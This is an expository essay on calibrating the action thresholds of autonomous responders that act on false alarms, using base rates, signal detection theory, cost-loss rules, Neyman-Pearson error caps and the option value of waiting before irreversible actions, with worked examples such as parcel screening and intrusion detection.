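# Calibrating autonomous responders when false alarms trigger costly irreversible actions

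## Systems that act on their own alarms

Some machines detect a danger and respond to it without a person's involvement. An implanted defibrillator, a device under the skin that monitors the heartbeat, delivers an electric shock when the rhythm looks lethal. An intrusion prevention system scans the traffic on a computer network and blocks whatever resembles an attack. Stock exchanges automatically halt trading after a sharp fall in prices, and some air-defence batteries can fire at an incoming missile without an operator's consent. All of these systems make mistakes, and only some of the mistakes can be undone. A technician can unblock an internet address in seconds, but nobody can take back a shock. Designers therefore have to decide how sure a system should be before it takes each kind of action.

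Each of these systems has two parts. The detector turns observations into an alarm, or into a probability that a threat is real. The responder acts on the detector's output, and is autonomous if it acts without waiting for a person. The two parts are often built into one device, which makes it easy to forget that they can fail separately. A responder can overreact to the output of a good detector, or be cautious enough to make a poor detector tolerable.

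The difference between alerting a person and acting automatically matters most when the alarm is false. A smoke sensor that goes off over burnt toast annoys a household for a minute. If the same sensor controls sprinklers, the same toast ruins the furniture, even though the sensor is just as accurate. Much of the research on alarms concerns systems that only alert a person. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes an operator who hears the alarm, bears the final responsibility, and can comply, ignore it or check it against other data. An autonomous responder acts without pausing for such a decision unless its designers build in a pause.

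### Hit rate, false alarm rate, base rate and precision

Four numbers describe how a detector performs in use. The hit rate is the share of real threats that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real threats. Precision, which medical writers call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms raised by real threats. People often confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, and the two can differ greatly.

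Suppose a security device has a hit rate of 99% and a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and that one network event in a million is malicious. Over a billion events, the counts would be as follows.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 990 | 999,999 | 1,000,989 |
| No alarm | 10 | 998,999,001 | 998,999,011 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Precision is 990 divided by 1,000,989, or about one real alarm in a thousand. The general formula is Bayes' theorem:

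precision = (hit rate × base rate) ÷ [(hit rate × base rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

Harmless events are so much more common than attacks that flagging one in a thousand of them produces far more alarms than catching nearly every attack. A perfect hit rate would add ten true alarms and leave precision almost unchanged. For half the alarms to be real, the device's false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about one in a million. At its current rate, a responder that blocked traffic at every alarm would block about a thousand harmless events for each malicious one.

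A detector's precision therefore depends on where it is used, so a value measured in one place cannot be assumed to hold in another. In a laboratory study, Manzey and colleagues varied how often critical events occurred to give participants alarms with precisions from 0.1 to 0.9. They also assume that operators can learn their alarms' precision from experience, but not the underlying hit rate or false alarm rate.

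Overlooking the base rate is called the base-rate fallacy, and Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made it a standard worry in computer security. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations whose logs collect a million records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With a perfect hit rate and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 67% of alarms would be real. A more realistic hit rate of 70% lowers that only to 58%. But at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector missed nothing. Axelsson concluded that intrusion detection is limited more by the ability to suppress false alarms than by the ability to recognise attacks.

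He then compared this requirement with published test results. Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity, had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Signature detectors, which match activity against known attack patterns, had more mixed results, and the best came close to the target.

Axelsson's arithmetic is sound, but his inputs were guesses, and he called his own probabilities "subjective at present". He treated all intrusions as one kind of event with a fixed size, and export restrictions kept him from examining the data behind the largest test he cited. He also wrote that nobody had yet shown that detectors could not meet the standard. His analysis has a further gap for autonomous responders because the alarms in his scenario go to a human security officer. Low precision makes those alarms useless because the officer stops paying attention to them. Axelsson inferred how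 many false alarms an officer would tolerate from studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants. He did not address how precise an alarm must be before a machine may block traffic in response to it.

In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, Erbacher (2022) judged that the base-rate fallacy remains a problem and that the field still lacks a clear idea of what counts as a low false alarm rate.

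### Why a stricter setting misses more

Making the detector harder to trigger reduces false alarms but increases the chance of missing a real event. Signal detection theory explains this tradeoff. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decisions and later to medical diagnosis, according to the Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets*.

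In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) explain the theory with an eye test for glaucoma, which tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In their simplified picture, healthy eyes show pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Plotted along one axis, the two groups form overlapping humps, with the healthy one on the left. The examiner picks a cut-off, say 30, and treats every reading at or above it as positive. The share of the diseased hump at or above the cut-off is the hit rate, and the share of the healthy hump at or above it is the false alarm rate.

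Lowering the cut-off catches more diseased eyes but also flags more healthy ones, and raising it does the reverse. Where the two distributions overlap, no cut-off improves both results, because diseased and healthy eyes produce the same readings there. Swets and colleagues give illustrative numbers for mammography. A radiologist who acts when the probability of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of 100 cancers and wrongly flag 20 of 100 healthy women. Acting at 2% instead might find 95 of the cancers and wrongly flag 50 of the healthy women.

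Plotting the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cut-off produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the point where the detector never raises an alarm to the point where it always does. Each cut-off is a point on the curve. Only a better detector, one whose scores for real and harmless cases overlap less, raises the curve. The area under it is a common measure of accuracy, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect detector. An area of 0.75 means that, given one randomly chosen real case and one randomly chosen harmless case, the detector ranks the real one higher three times out of four.

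Another measure is the distance between the centres of the humps. The perception study *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025) briefly sets out the simplest version of the theory, in which both humps are bell curves of equal width and the distance follows directly from the hit rate and the false alarm rate. For the security device above, the distance is about 5.4 standard deviations, which is very good separation. If the engineers keep that detector but raise the cut-off until only one harmless event in a million sets it off, the hit rate falls from 99% to about 75%. Precision rises from 0.1% to about 43%, but one attack in four gets through instead of one in a hundred. Real data rarely follow a bell curve that far into its tails, so the exact figures mean little, but raising the cut-off would still increase precision and lower the hit rate.

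Lie-detector screening involves the same trade-off, and its false alarms harm people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and assumes the test has an area under the curve of 0.90, which is more than the evidence supports. A lenient cut-off flags eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees. A strict one flags two spies and 39 loyal employees, so about 95% of the people who fail the test are still innocent.

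Low base rates are the main reason these alarms are so often false. The National Research Council calculated that a weaker test, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 and a cut-off that catches half of all liars, has a precision of 81% among criminal suspects of whom half are guilty. In a workforce where one person in a thousand is a serious risk, the same test at the same cut-off has a precision of about 0.4%. The Council accepted such a poor detector only on condition that the response to an alarm was mild. It advised that, if agencies screen employees this way at all, a failed test should only start a detailed investigation and should never be the basis for a personnel decision.

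### Two meanings of "calibrate"

Engineers use "calibrate" in two senses. Calibrating a detector means making its probabilities match how often threats are real, so that about 30% of the cases it rates at 30% turn out to be real. Calibrating a responder means setting its action thresholds. An action threshold is the probability of a real threat above which a given action has less expected harm than its alternatives. Records of past cases can show whether a detector is calibrated, but setting a threshold also requires judging how bad each kind of mistake would be.

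A system can estimate probabilities well but choose its actions badly, or the reverse. If the security device from the worked example attached a probability to its alarms, a calibrated figure would average about 0.1%. If it displayed "99% confidence" because its hit rate is 99%, the figure would be too high by a factor of nearly a thousand, and a responder with a sensible threshold would act almost entirely on false alarms. Even an accurate figure of 0.1% does not determine the right response. It might justify writing a line in a log or asking a user to re-enter a password, but still be far too low to justify cutting a hospital off from the internet. Calibration also does not make a detector useful. A detector that gave every event the base rate of one in a million would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish an attack from a software update.

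Swets and colleagues separate estimating a probability from choosing the threshold for acting on it. They criticise prediction programs that output only a yes or a no, because such programs hide a threshold that may not suit the place where people use them. They add that when several actions of different severity are available, each can have its own threshold on the same probability scale. Deriving those thresholds from costs is a separate calculation, and the cost of a wrong action includes the trouble of undoing it.

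### Degrees of reversibility

Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observes that every loss is strictly irreversible because of the flow of time. A word that covers every loss cannot help anyone choose between actions. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that rely on these terms and found that about three quarters never define them. Some of the articles used "irreversible" for a change that nothing could ever reverse, such as an extinction, while others used it for one that would outlast any period people care about.

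Treating reversibility as a matter of degree is more useful. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) does this for public policy, using three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke them, and whether a substitute exists for what was lost. For an automatic responder, the practical questions are how completely someone can undo the action, how long that takes, and how much it costs.

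An action may be easy to mostly undo but extremely hard to undo completely. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of flour spilled on a floor. One sweep picks up most of it, but the last grains are nearly impossible to find. The effects that remain may or may not matter.

Pols and Romijn (2013) argue in *Irreversible Social Change* that a change is reversible or irreversible only for a particular party, with that party's lifetime, resources and values. A government can repeal a law that an individual citizen has to live under. Similarly, a security team that blocks a shopkeeper's network address by mistake can lift the block at will, but the shopkeeper has to wait for the team to do it.

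Common automatic actions vary widely on this scale. A trading halt is largely reversible because the exchange reopens within minutes or hours at modest expense, though investors lose the trades they would have made in the meantime. Unblocking an address is faster and cheaper, since someone only has to delete the rule, but a sale lost because of the block may be gone for good. A heart shock lasts a fraction of a second and cannot be undone, although a patient usually survives an unnecessary one. A missile launch is at the far end because no amount of time or money can bring back the people the missile kills.

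This scale supports restraint only where holding back does no permanent harm. In those cases, there is good reason to delay an action that is hard to undo until more evidence arrives, and economists quantify the benefit as the value of waiting. Pols and Romijn imagine a case where the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and only killing the tigers would save the antelopes. One species disappears either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either course. The same problem often arises with an implanted defibrillator, because a needless shock is irreversible, but so is the death of a patient whose device withheld a shock when the heart had stopped pumping blood.

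## How sure is sure enough

An action threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a responder can only act or do nothing, and its detector supplies a calibrated probability, p, that the threat is real. Acting on a harmless case costs C, and acting on a real threat averts a loss L. Over many cases with the same p, acting costs (1 − p) × C on average and saves p × L. It therefore pays when

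p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a needless action does 1 unit of harm and a warranted one prevents 9, the responder should act whenever the probability that action is warranted exceeds 10%. The threshold rises above 50% only when a needless action does more harm than a warranted one prevents.

Both quantities compare acting with not acting, so L covers only the damage the action prevents, minus any harm the action does. If a sprinkler saves half of a burning building, L is half the total loss minus the water damage. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, derives the same ratio for the general case, in which each of the four combinations of action and outcome has its own cost.

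Only the ratio matters for the decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows that multiplying every cost by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best choice unchanged. One example is a bank that screens card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it 20 dollars because it annoys a customer. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, while approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a 50-dollar payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 23%, but a 2,000-dollar payment when it exceeds 3%. The detector therefore needs a different threshold for each size of payment, and the bank will rightly refuse many large payments that are probably genuine.

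The rule also gives the precision an alarm needs to justify an automatic block, a question Axelsson left open. For a detector that gives only a yes or a no, precision has to exceed C ÷ (C + L). At the 2% precision in Axelsson's worst scenario, blocking at every alarm is worthwhile only if stopping an intrusion prevents at least fifty times the harm a wrongful block causes. For the device with one real alarm in a thousand, it would have to prevent about a thousand times the harm.

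### Where the base rate enters

The base rate does not appear in the formula because it is already inside p. Writing the rule in terms of the evidence makes it visible. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if the case is harmless. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a real threat equal the odds before the evidence arrived multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The responder should then act when

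likelihood ratio > (C ÷ L) × (1 − base rate) ÷ base rate

Swets and colleagues give this formula in terms of benefits and costs, and credit it to work on signal detection from 1954. The required likelihood ratio is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best cut-off. In their example, being right about severe weather matters twice as much as being right about its absence, and the two are equally likely beforehand. The required ratio is one half, so a forecaster should warn even when the evidence slightly favours calm weather. If severe weather came on only one day in a thousand, the required ratio would be about 500.

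When the base rate of attacks changes, a threshold stated as a probability can stay the same as long as the detector's probabilities are adjusted for the new rate, but a cut-off on the detector's raw score has to change. Elkan derives the adjustment for a detector trained on data with a different share of real threats than it meets in the field. Suppose engineers train a detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it gives a new event a 90% probability of being an attack. If only 1% of events in the field are attacks, the correct probability is about 8%. A responder with a 10% threshold would act on the uncorrected figure but not on the corrected one. The correction assumes that attacks and harmless events each look the same in training and in the field, and that only their proportions differ.

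### Adding a reversible option

Many responders have options between doing nothing and taking the harshest action. For example, a machine that screens parcels for dangerous contents can let a parcel through, hold it in storage, or destroy it. The costs below are in arbitrary units.

| Action | Harmless parcel | Dangerous parcel | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100p |
| Hold reversibly | 2 | 30 | 2 + 28p |
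| Destroy | 40 | 5 | 40 − 35p |

If the machine could not hold parcels, destroying a harmless one would cost 40 and destroying a dangerous one would save 95. The threshold would be 40 ÷ (40 + 95), or about 0.30.

With the hold available, the machine should start holding parcels when the probability of danger reaches 2 ÷ 72, or about 0.03. It should destroy a parcel only when that has a lower expected cost than holding it, rather than a lower expected cost than doing nothing. Destroying a harmless parcel costs 38 more than holding it, which is almost as large a penalty as before. But destroying a dangerous parcel saves only 25 more than holding it, because the hold already prevents most of the damage. The threshold for destruction is therefore 38 ÷ 63, or about 0.60. At a probability of 0.45, doing nothing has an expected cost of 45, destruction about 24 and holding about 15, so the machine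 should hold the parcel, although it would be right to destroy it if it had no store.

Any middle option that is best over some range of probabilities raises the threshold for the harsher action in this way. The size of the increase depends on how well the middle option contains a real threat and how easily someone can undo it. If a dangerous parcel in the store did 60 units of damage instead of 30, the threshold for destruction would fall to 0.41. If it did 5 or less, destruction would never be worthwhile, since holding would do no more damage than destruction whether the parcel was dangerous or harmless. A hold that is harder to undo does more damage when the parcel is harmless. If that damage were 20 units instead of 2, perhaps because the parcels contained medicine people needed the same day, the threshold would be 0.22 for holding and 0.44 for destruction.

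The hold also makes the machine intervene much more readily. It now acts at a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.30, and 97 of every 100 parcels rated at 0.03 are harmless. Designers who add a milder option because it does little harm should check that this is still true when the machine uses it that often.

Medicine has a similar scheme. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. The test gives the doctor new information. The parcel calculation leaves out anything staff learn while the parcel is held, and including it would make holding even more attractive.

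### When most warnings should be false

Weather forecasters have used a version of this rule since the 1920s. In their cost-loss model, a person can pay C for protection or risk losing L if bad weather comes. Protection costs the same whether or not bad weather comes, so it saves L − C when it does, and the threshold simplifies to C ÷ L. Richardson collects estimates of this ratio from earlier studies: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Because these ratios are so low, protection is often worth paying for even when bad weather is unlikely.

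Forecast users should not all act at the same probability, but a yes-or-no forecast forces them to, as NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* points out. Richardson tested five-day forecasts of rain over the northern hemisphere in the winter of 2001–02. The yes-or-no version helped only users whose cost-loss ratio (the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents) was between about 0.2 and 0.6. Probabilities helped a much wider range of users when each acted at the right threshold.

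*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the model to Aesop's fable. In this version, the villagers' response costs $60 (six people each lose an hour's work worth $10) and a wolf attack costs $600 (three sheep). The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks a wolf is at least 10% likely. Up to 90% of his warnings could be false without any mistake on his part. (Roulston and Smith call this share the "false alarm rate", though it is the complement of precision.) The share would reach 90% only if every warning barely cleared the threshold. If the boy's probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 45% of his warnings would be false.

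Roulston and Smith add the cry-wolf effect to the model by letting compliance fall as more warnings prove false. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold, so a 30% threshold gets 30% compliance. When the precaution costs very little, this raises the best threshold from nearly zero to about 58%. They chose this relation to make the algebra easy, and they concede that nobody understands the real one well. An autonomous responder does not depend on anyone's compliance, so the cry-wolf effect gives its designers less reason to raise the threshold, unless people are likely to switch it off.

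### Capping errors instead of pricing them

Engineers can also set a cut-off without assigning costs. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, fixed the chance of one kind of error in advance and looked for the test that made the other kind as rare as possible. For a detector, that means capping the false alarm rate and maximizing the hit rate within that cap. They proved that the best test compares the likelihood ratio with a constant. The cost rule has the same form, but its constant depends on the costs and the base rate instead of the cap.

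A cap on false alarms therefore implies a ratio between the harm a correct response prevents and the harm a wrongful one causes, even if nobody states it. For the security device, again assuming bell-curve scores, a cap of one false alarm per million harmless events is the best choice only if stopping an attack prevents about 15 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. If attacks became ten times as common, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 1.5. An organisation that kept the cap would be acting as though each attack had become less serious, although only the number of attacks had changed.

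Capping still has practical advantages. It does not require a base rate, which may be unknown or shift from week to week, and an outside inspector can check a false alarm rate more easily than a cost estimate. The check needs a lot of data, however. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, it would have to process about three million harmless events before anyone could be 95% confident that its false alarm rate was below one in a million. Tuning a cut-off to meet the cap exactly on past data is not enough, because performance tends to be worse on new cases than on the sample, as *Tightening Control in Neyman--Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) discusses.

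Capping one error rate can also leave the other very high. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, show this with data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. When they capped one error rate at 25% and required a verdict on everyone, the other was well above 25%. To fix this, they add a second cut-off on the likelihood ratio. Cases between the two cut-offs get no verdict and can go to someone for further assessment. Among the people who do get a verdict, both error rates stay under 25%. A responder that leaves cases undecided also needs a safe place to put them, like the store for the parcels.

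Neyman and Pearson thought that the investigator had to decide how strict a test should be, because mathematics could not settle it. They recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, and wrote that the answer depends partly on whether "the punishment [is] death or fine". The cost rule requires the investigator to write this decision down, and most objections to the rule are about whether anyone can do that.

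### Objections to the cost rule

Designers rarely know the costs exactly, but a rough range is often enough to decide most cases. If the cost of destroying a harmless parcel lay anywhere between 20 and 80, the threshold for destruction would lie between 0.42 and 0.76. The machine should hold a parcel rated at 0.2 and destroy one rated at 0.9 wherever in that range the cost falls. More research on costs would help only with parcels rated between 0.42 and 0.76.

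Detectors can also be judged over a range of thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) considers tamoxifen, a drug that doctors prescribe to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Guidelines disagree on whether to offer it at a risk of 1.66% or 3%. Under the cost rule, they disagree on whether treating a woman who would otherwise develop cancer does 59 or 32 times as much good as treating a woman who would not does harm. The paper compares four models that predict the disease. The one tuned to a 2% threshold performed worst when averaged over all possible thresholds, but best between 1.66% and 3%. It still performed best when those limits were changed moderately.

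Researchers who don't state how harmful each kind of error is still make an assumption about it when they choose a measure. Flores and colleagues also surveyed 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy, the share of cases a model classifies correctly, was the most common measure at two of them. Accuracy is the right measure only if false alarms and missed cases are equally harmful, an assumption few researchers would defend for a cancer test.

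Some harms, such as delayed parcels and injuries, may have no common unit. The rule does not require one based on money. Elkan allows a cost to be wasted time or the severity of an illness, and Richardson describes a way to elicit the numbers. A person ranks the outcomes, then chooses between a middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which that person cannot decide give the value of the middling outcome. Someone who believes that no number of delays could outweigh an injury will refuse every such gamble, and a cap on the injury rate describes that person's goal more accurately. But a responder with a cap still trades delays against injuries at some rate, and its designers should work out that rate before they reject the idea of setting one.

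The losses also tend to fall on different people. CREATE's *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), from a US homeland security research centre, describes algorithms that help decide which passengers get extra screening or go on a no-fly list. A wrongly listed passenger bears most of the harm, while everybody else benefits from a correct listing. An operator that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low. Suppose the company that runs the parcel machine bears 5 of the 40 units lost when it destroys a harmless parcel, and the owner bears the rest. Destruction then becomes worthwhile for the company at 0.11 instead of 0.60. Making the company compensate owners in full would bring its threshold back to 0.60.

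Counting the harm to everyone corrects the total but does not ensure that the harm is shared fairly. A threshold that minimises total harm could still place most of the false alarms on the same few people. Preventing that takes a separate limit. Where the people affected can choose for themselves, each can have a personal threshold. Flores and colleagues note that men facing screening for prostate cancer may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. A doctor can ask a patient about this, but when a device blocks an internet address within milliseconds, there is no time to consult the address's owner.

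The formula looks least plausible when L is enormous. If a needless action causes a loss of 1 and a warranted one averts a loss of a billion, the threshold is about one in a billion, and almost any evidence would be enough. This is less strange for inexpensive precautions, since people install sprinklers in buildings that will probably never burn. It would be alarming for a destructive action, but such an action usually makes C large too. For example, the air-defence battery on a ship carrying 200 people might detect an approaching aircraft that may be an attacker that would kill everyone on the ship, or an airliner with 300 passengers. If only lives are counted and the battery never misses, the threshold for firing is 300 ÷ 500, or 0.60. If the battery stopped an attacker only half the time, firing at one would save 100 lives on average and the threshold would rise to 0.75, because the size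 of the threat lowers the threshold only to the extent that the action removes it.

A reversible option can be the best choice across much of the range where the evidence is weak. Suppose that letting a dangerous parcel through cost a million units instead of 100. The machine should then hold any parcel whose probability of being dangerous is above about two in a million, but the threshold for destroying it would still be 0.60, because that threshold depends only on how destroying compares with holding. Holding works only if the store contains the danger. If a dangerous parcel did 10,000 units of damage in the store, the machine should destroy anything rated above 0.4%.

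Most detectors also can't support a threshold as low as two in a million. Confirming such a probability would take a record of many millions of cases, and if the detector couldn't confidently rate any parcel below that level, the machine would hold every parcel. The designers would then be choosing whether to take a standing precaution with all the mail, such as opening it in a reinforced room, and they can weigh the cost of that without a detector.

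The formula does favour acting on very weak evidence when the possible loss is vast, no reversible action would contain it, and the permanent action does little harm by comparison. Designers can refuse to act on probabilities too small for any record to confirm, but that limit reflects how far they trust the detector and cannot be derived from C and L.

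## Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

The cost rule C ÷ (C + L) assumes the responder has only one chance to decide. A responder that waits can often still act a minute later, when it may know more, but a machine that has destroyed a parcel cannot use the result of a second scan. Destroying the parcel therefore loses both the parcel and whatever the machine would have gained by acting on that result. Economists began to measure this additional loss in the 1970s, when they studied whether to build on wild land.

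### Land that nobody can restore

The argument comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and from a separate 1974 paper by Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets it out in its simplest form. In each of two periods, an owner chooses whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, while preserved land can still be developed or preserved. In the first period, the owner does not know how much each use will be worth in the second, but finds out before the second begins. The owner wants the highest expected benefit over both periods and need not dislike risk.

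Suppose that in the second period development will be worth either 30 more than preservation or 20 less, with equal chances. An owner who develops at once can expect to gain 5 in that period. An owner who waits will develop only if the news is good, gaining 30 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 15 on average. Without news, waiting would be worth only 5, because the owner would do best to develop in the second period anyway. The difference of 10 is the quasi-option value, the expected gain from being able to use later information because the irreversible step has not yet been taken. Developing at once is worthwhile only if it earns at least 10 more than preservation in the first period.

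Quasi-option value is never negative, because someone who receives new information can always ignore it. It does not depend on caution, so even an owner who is indifferent to risk should count it. A planner who replaces uncertain future benefits with their averages will develop too readily. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, did this.

Henry's version, the irreversibility effect, is the prediction that someone who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this in portfolio and investment decisions, and participants' choices strongly supported it.

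The argument for waiting fails if the owner learns nothing by waiting. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the chance to learn as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers projects where only an irreversible commitment produces new information. A reversible choice can also produce information. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (2024) models a customer who keeps learning about a product by using it.

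The information must also arrive in time. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that, for AI agents that plan ahead, a branching plan beats a fixed one only if, before the irreversible outcome, the agent observes something that changes its best next move.

### Factories and the option to postpone

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied a similar idea to business in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In the basic example, as Fisher presents it, a firm can build a factory that produces one widget per period forever, but it cannot recover the cost of building it. Suppose the factory costs $1,000, widgets sell for $100 this year, and from next year the price will be either $150 or $50 forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit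 of $100. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is about $295 in today's money. Postponing a project can therefore be better even when starting it now has a positive expected profit.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that quasi-option value and Dixit and Pindyck's option value are different quantities, contrary to Fisher's argument that they are the same. The paper extends an earlier correction by Mensink and Requate. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the owner waits. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net value of waiting, given that the owner will learn, so it subtracts the benefits lost by delaying. A positive quasi-option value therefore doesn't justify a delay on its own, because it leaves out those losses.

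### A threshold that counts the delay

Both quantities appear when the parcel machine can wait. Without a store, destroying a harmless parcel costs 40 and destroying a dangerous one averts 95, which gives a threshold of 0.30. Suppose now that the machine can pause for a second scan that always reveals the truth. If the parcel is dangerous, the pause adds a delay cost, d. Compared with destroying the parcel at once, waiting saves 40 if it is harmless and loses d if it is dangerous. The machine should destroy it at once only when

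p × d > (1 − p) × 40

which rearranges to

p > 40 ÷ (40 + d)

With d at 10, the threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.80. The 95 drops out of the formula because the machine destroys a dangerous parcel either way, now or after the scan. As long as d is below 95, the case for acting now depends on how much damage the delay adds, so even an enormous threat may not justify destroying the parcel before the scan.

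For a parcel rated at 0.45, destroying it at once is worth 20.75 more on average than doing nothing, and waiting is worth 38.25 more than doing nothing. The difference of 17.5 is Dixit and Pindyck's option value. It equals a quasi-option value of 22, which is the 55% chance that the scan prevents a loss multiplied by the loss of 40, minus an expected delay cost of 4.5. As p rises, the quasi-option value shrinks and the expected delay cost grows, until both equal 8 at p = 0.80.

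Real scans make mistakes. If the second scan has hit rate h and false alarm rate f, and the machine acts on its result, some dangerous parcels will slip through after the wait and the machine will still destroy some harmless ones. Destroying at once is then better than waiting when

p × [95 − h × (95 − d)] > (1 − p) × 40 × (1 − f)

A perfect scan turns this back into the simpler formula. With d at 10, the thresholds are as follows.

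| Second scan | Wait for the scan above | Destroy at once above |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0 | 0.80 |
| Hit rate 90%, false alarm rate 10% | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Hit rate 70%, false alarm rate 30% | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Uninformative | never | 0.30 |

A less accurate scan narrows the range of probabilities in which waiting is worthwhile at both ends. At the upper end, the machine loses less by acting immediately. At the lower end, even an alarm from a poor scan would leave the probability too low to justify destruction, so the scan cannot change the decision. An engineer who wants to justify a high threshold for an irreversible action therefore has to show both that the delay will do little harm and that the later evidence will be good.

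In the table, waiting is assumed to cause no loss when the parcel is harmless. If every pause caused the owner a loss of 2 units, on top of the loss from delay when the parcel is dangerous, the threshold for immediate destruction with a perfect scan would fall from 0.80 to 0.76. The machine should then also let parcels rated below about 0.02 go without a second scan.

### When learning does not favour the flexible choice

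When an irreversible action is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information never makes it more attractive, as Epstein (1980) proved in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*. Better information raises the value of holding back but not the value of acting, because someone who has already acted cannot use it, so if holding back was the best choice before, it remains the best choice.

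When an action can be taken in degrees, Epstein found that the prospect of better information does not always favor doing less of it. A planner who can pave any share of a farm should pave less when better information is coming, but a saver may spend more. In Epstein's model, a person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods and gets some news about the return on later savings before the second decision. Spending is irreversible, so the irreversibility effect implies that the prospect of better news should make the person save more at first. This happens only if the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes risk, is below one. Above one, the person saves less. Better news gives the person a reason to save more in order to take advantage of a good return, but it also improves later decisions, so the person can afford to spend more now.

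Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that has to buy its machinery before it knows the price of its product and hires workers later. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, replied that this case is not a real exception. The firm can neither add nor get rid of machinery later, so buying less does not always keep it more flexible. If workers can easily replace machines, a small stock leaves a wider range of output open, and if they cannot, a large stock does. If flexibility is measured by that range, the prospect of learning does push the firm towards it. They accept the savings case as an exception, though a special one. In their simulations, it results from people's reluctance to shift spending between periods, not from risk aversion itself.

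Researchers have not yet settled how often the effect fails. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) concludes that only a restricted class of preferences seems to produce it for every possible signal. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) also found that some conclusions need modifying when an owner can develop part of the land.

A heart shock or a missile launch is close to all-or-nothing, so Epstein's simple proof covers the decision whether to act now, provided that waiting keeps the choice open. The proof gives no such guarantee for a responder that decides how many computers to disconnect or how many flights to ground, so its designers have to work out the best first step for their own costs. The firm's problem has a counterpart in emergency planning, where the flexible choice may be to commit more resources early. A city that sends ambulances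 towards a suspected disaster uses resources it cannot recover, but it has more options when it learns what has happened.

### When holding back is irreversible too

The main objection to waiting is that inaction can also cause irreversible harm, as when a defibrillator withholds a shock that the patient needed. The OECD chapter makes the same point about policy, where both the benefits and the costs of acting may be irreversible. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, notes that delay often reduces the benefits of an action gradually and sometimes eliminates the chance to act.

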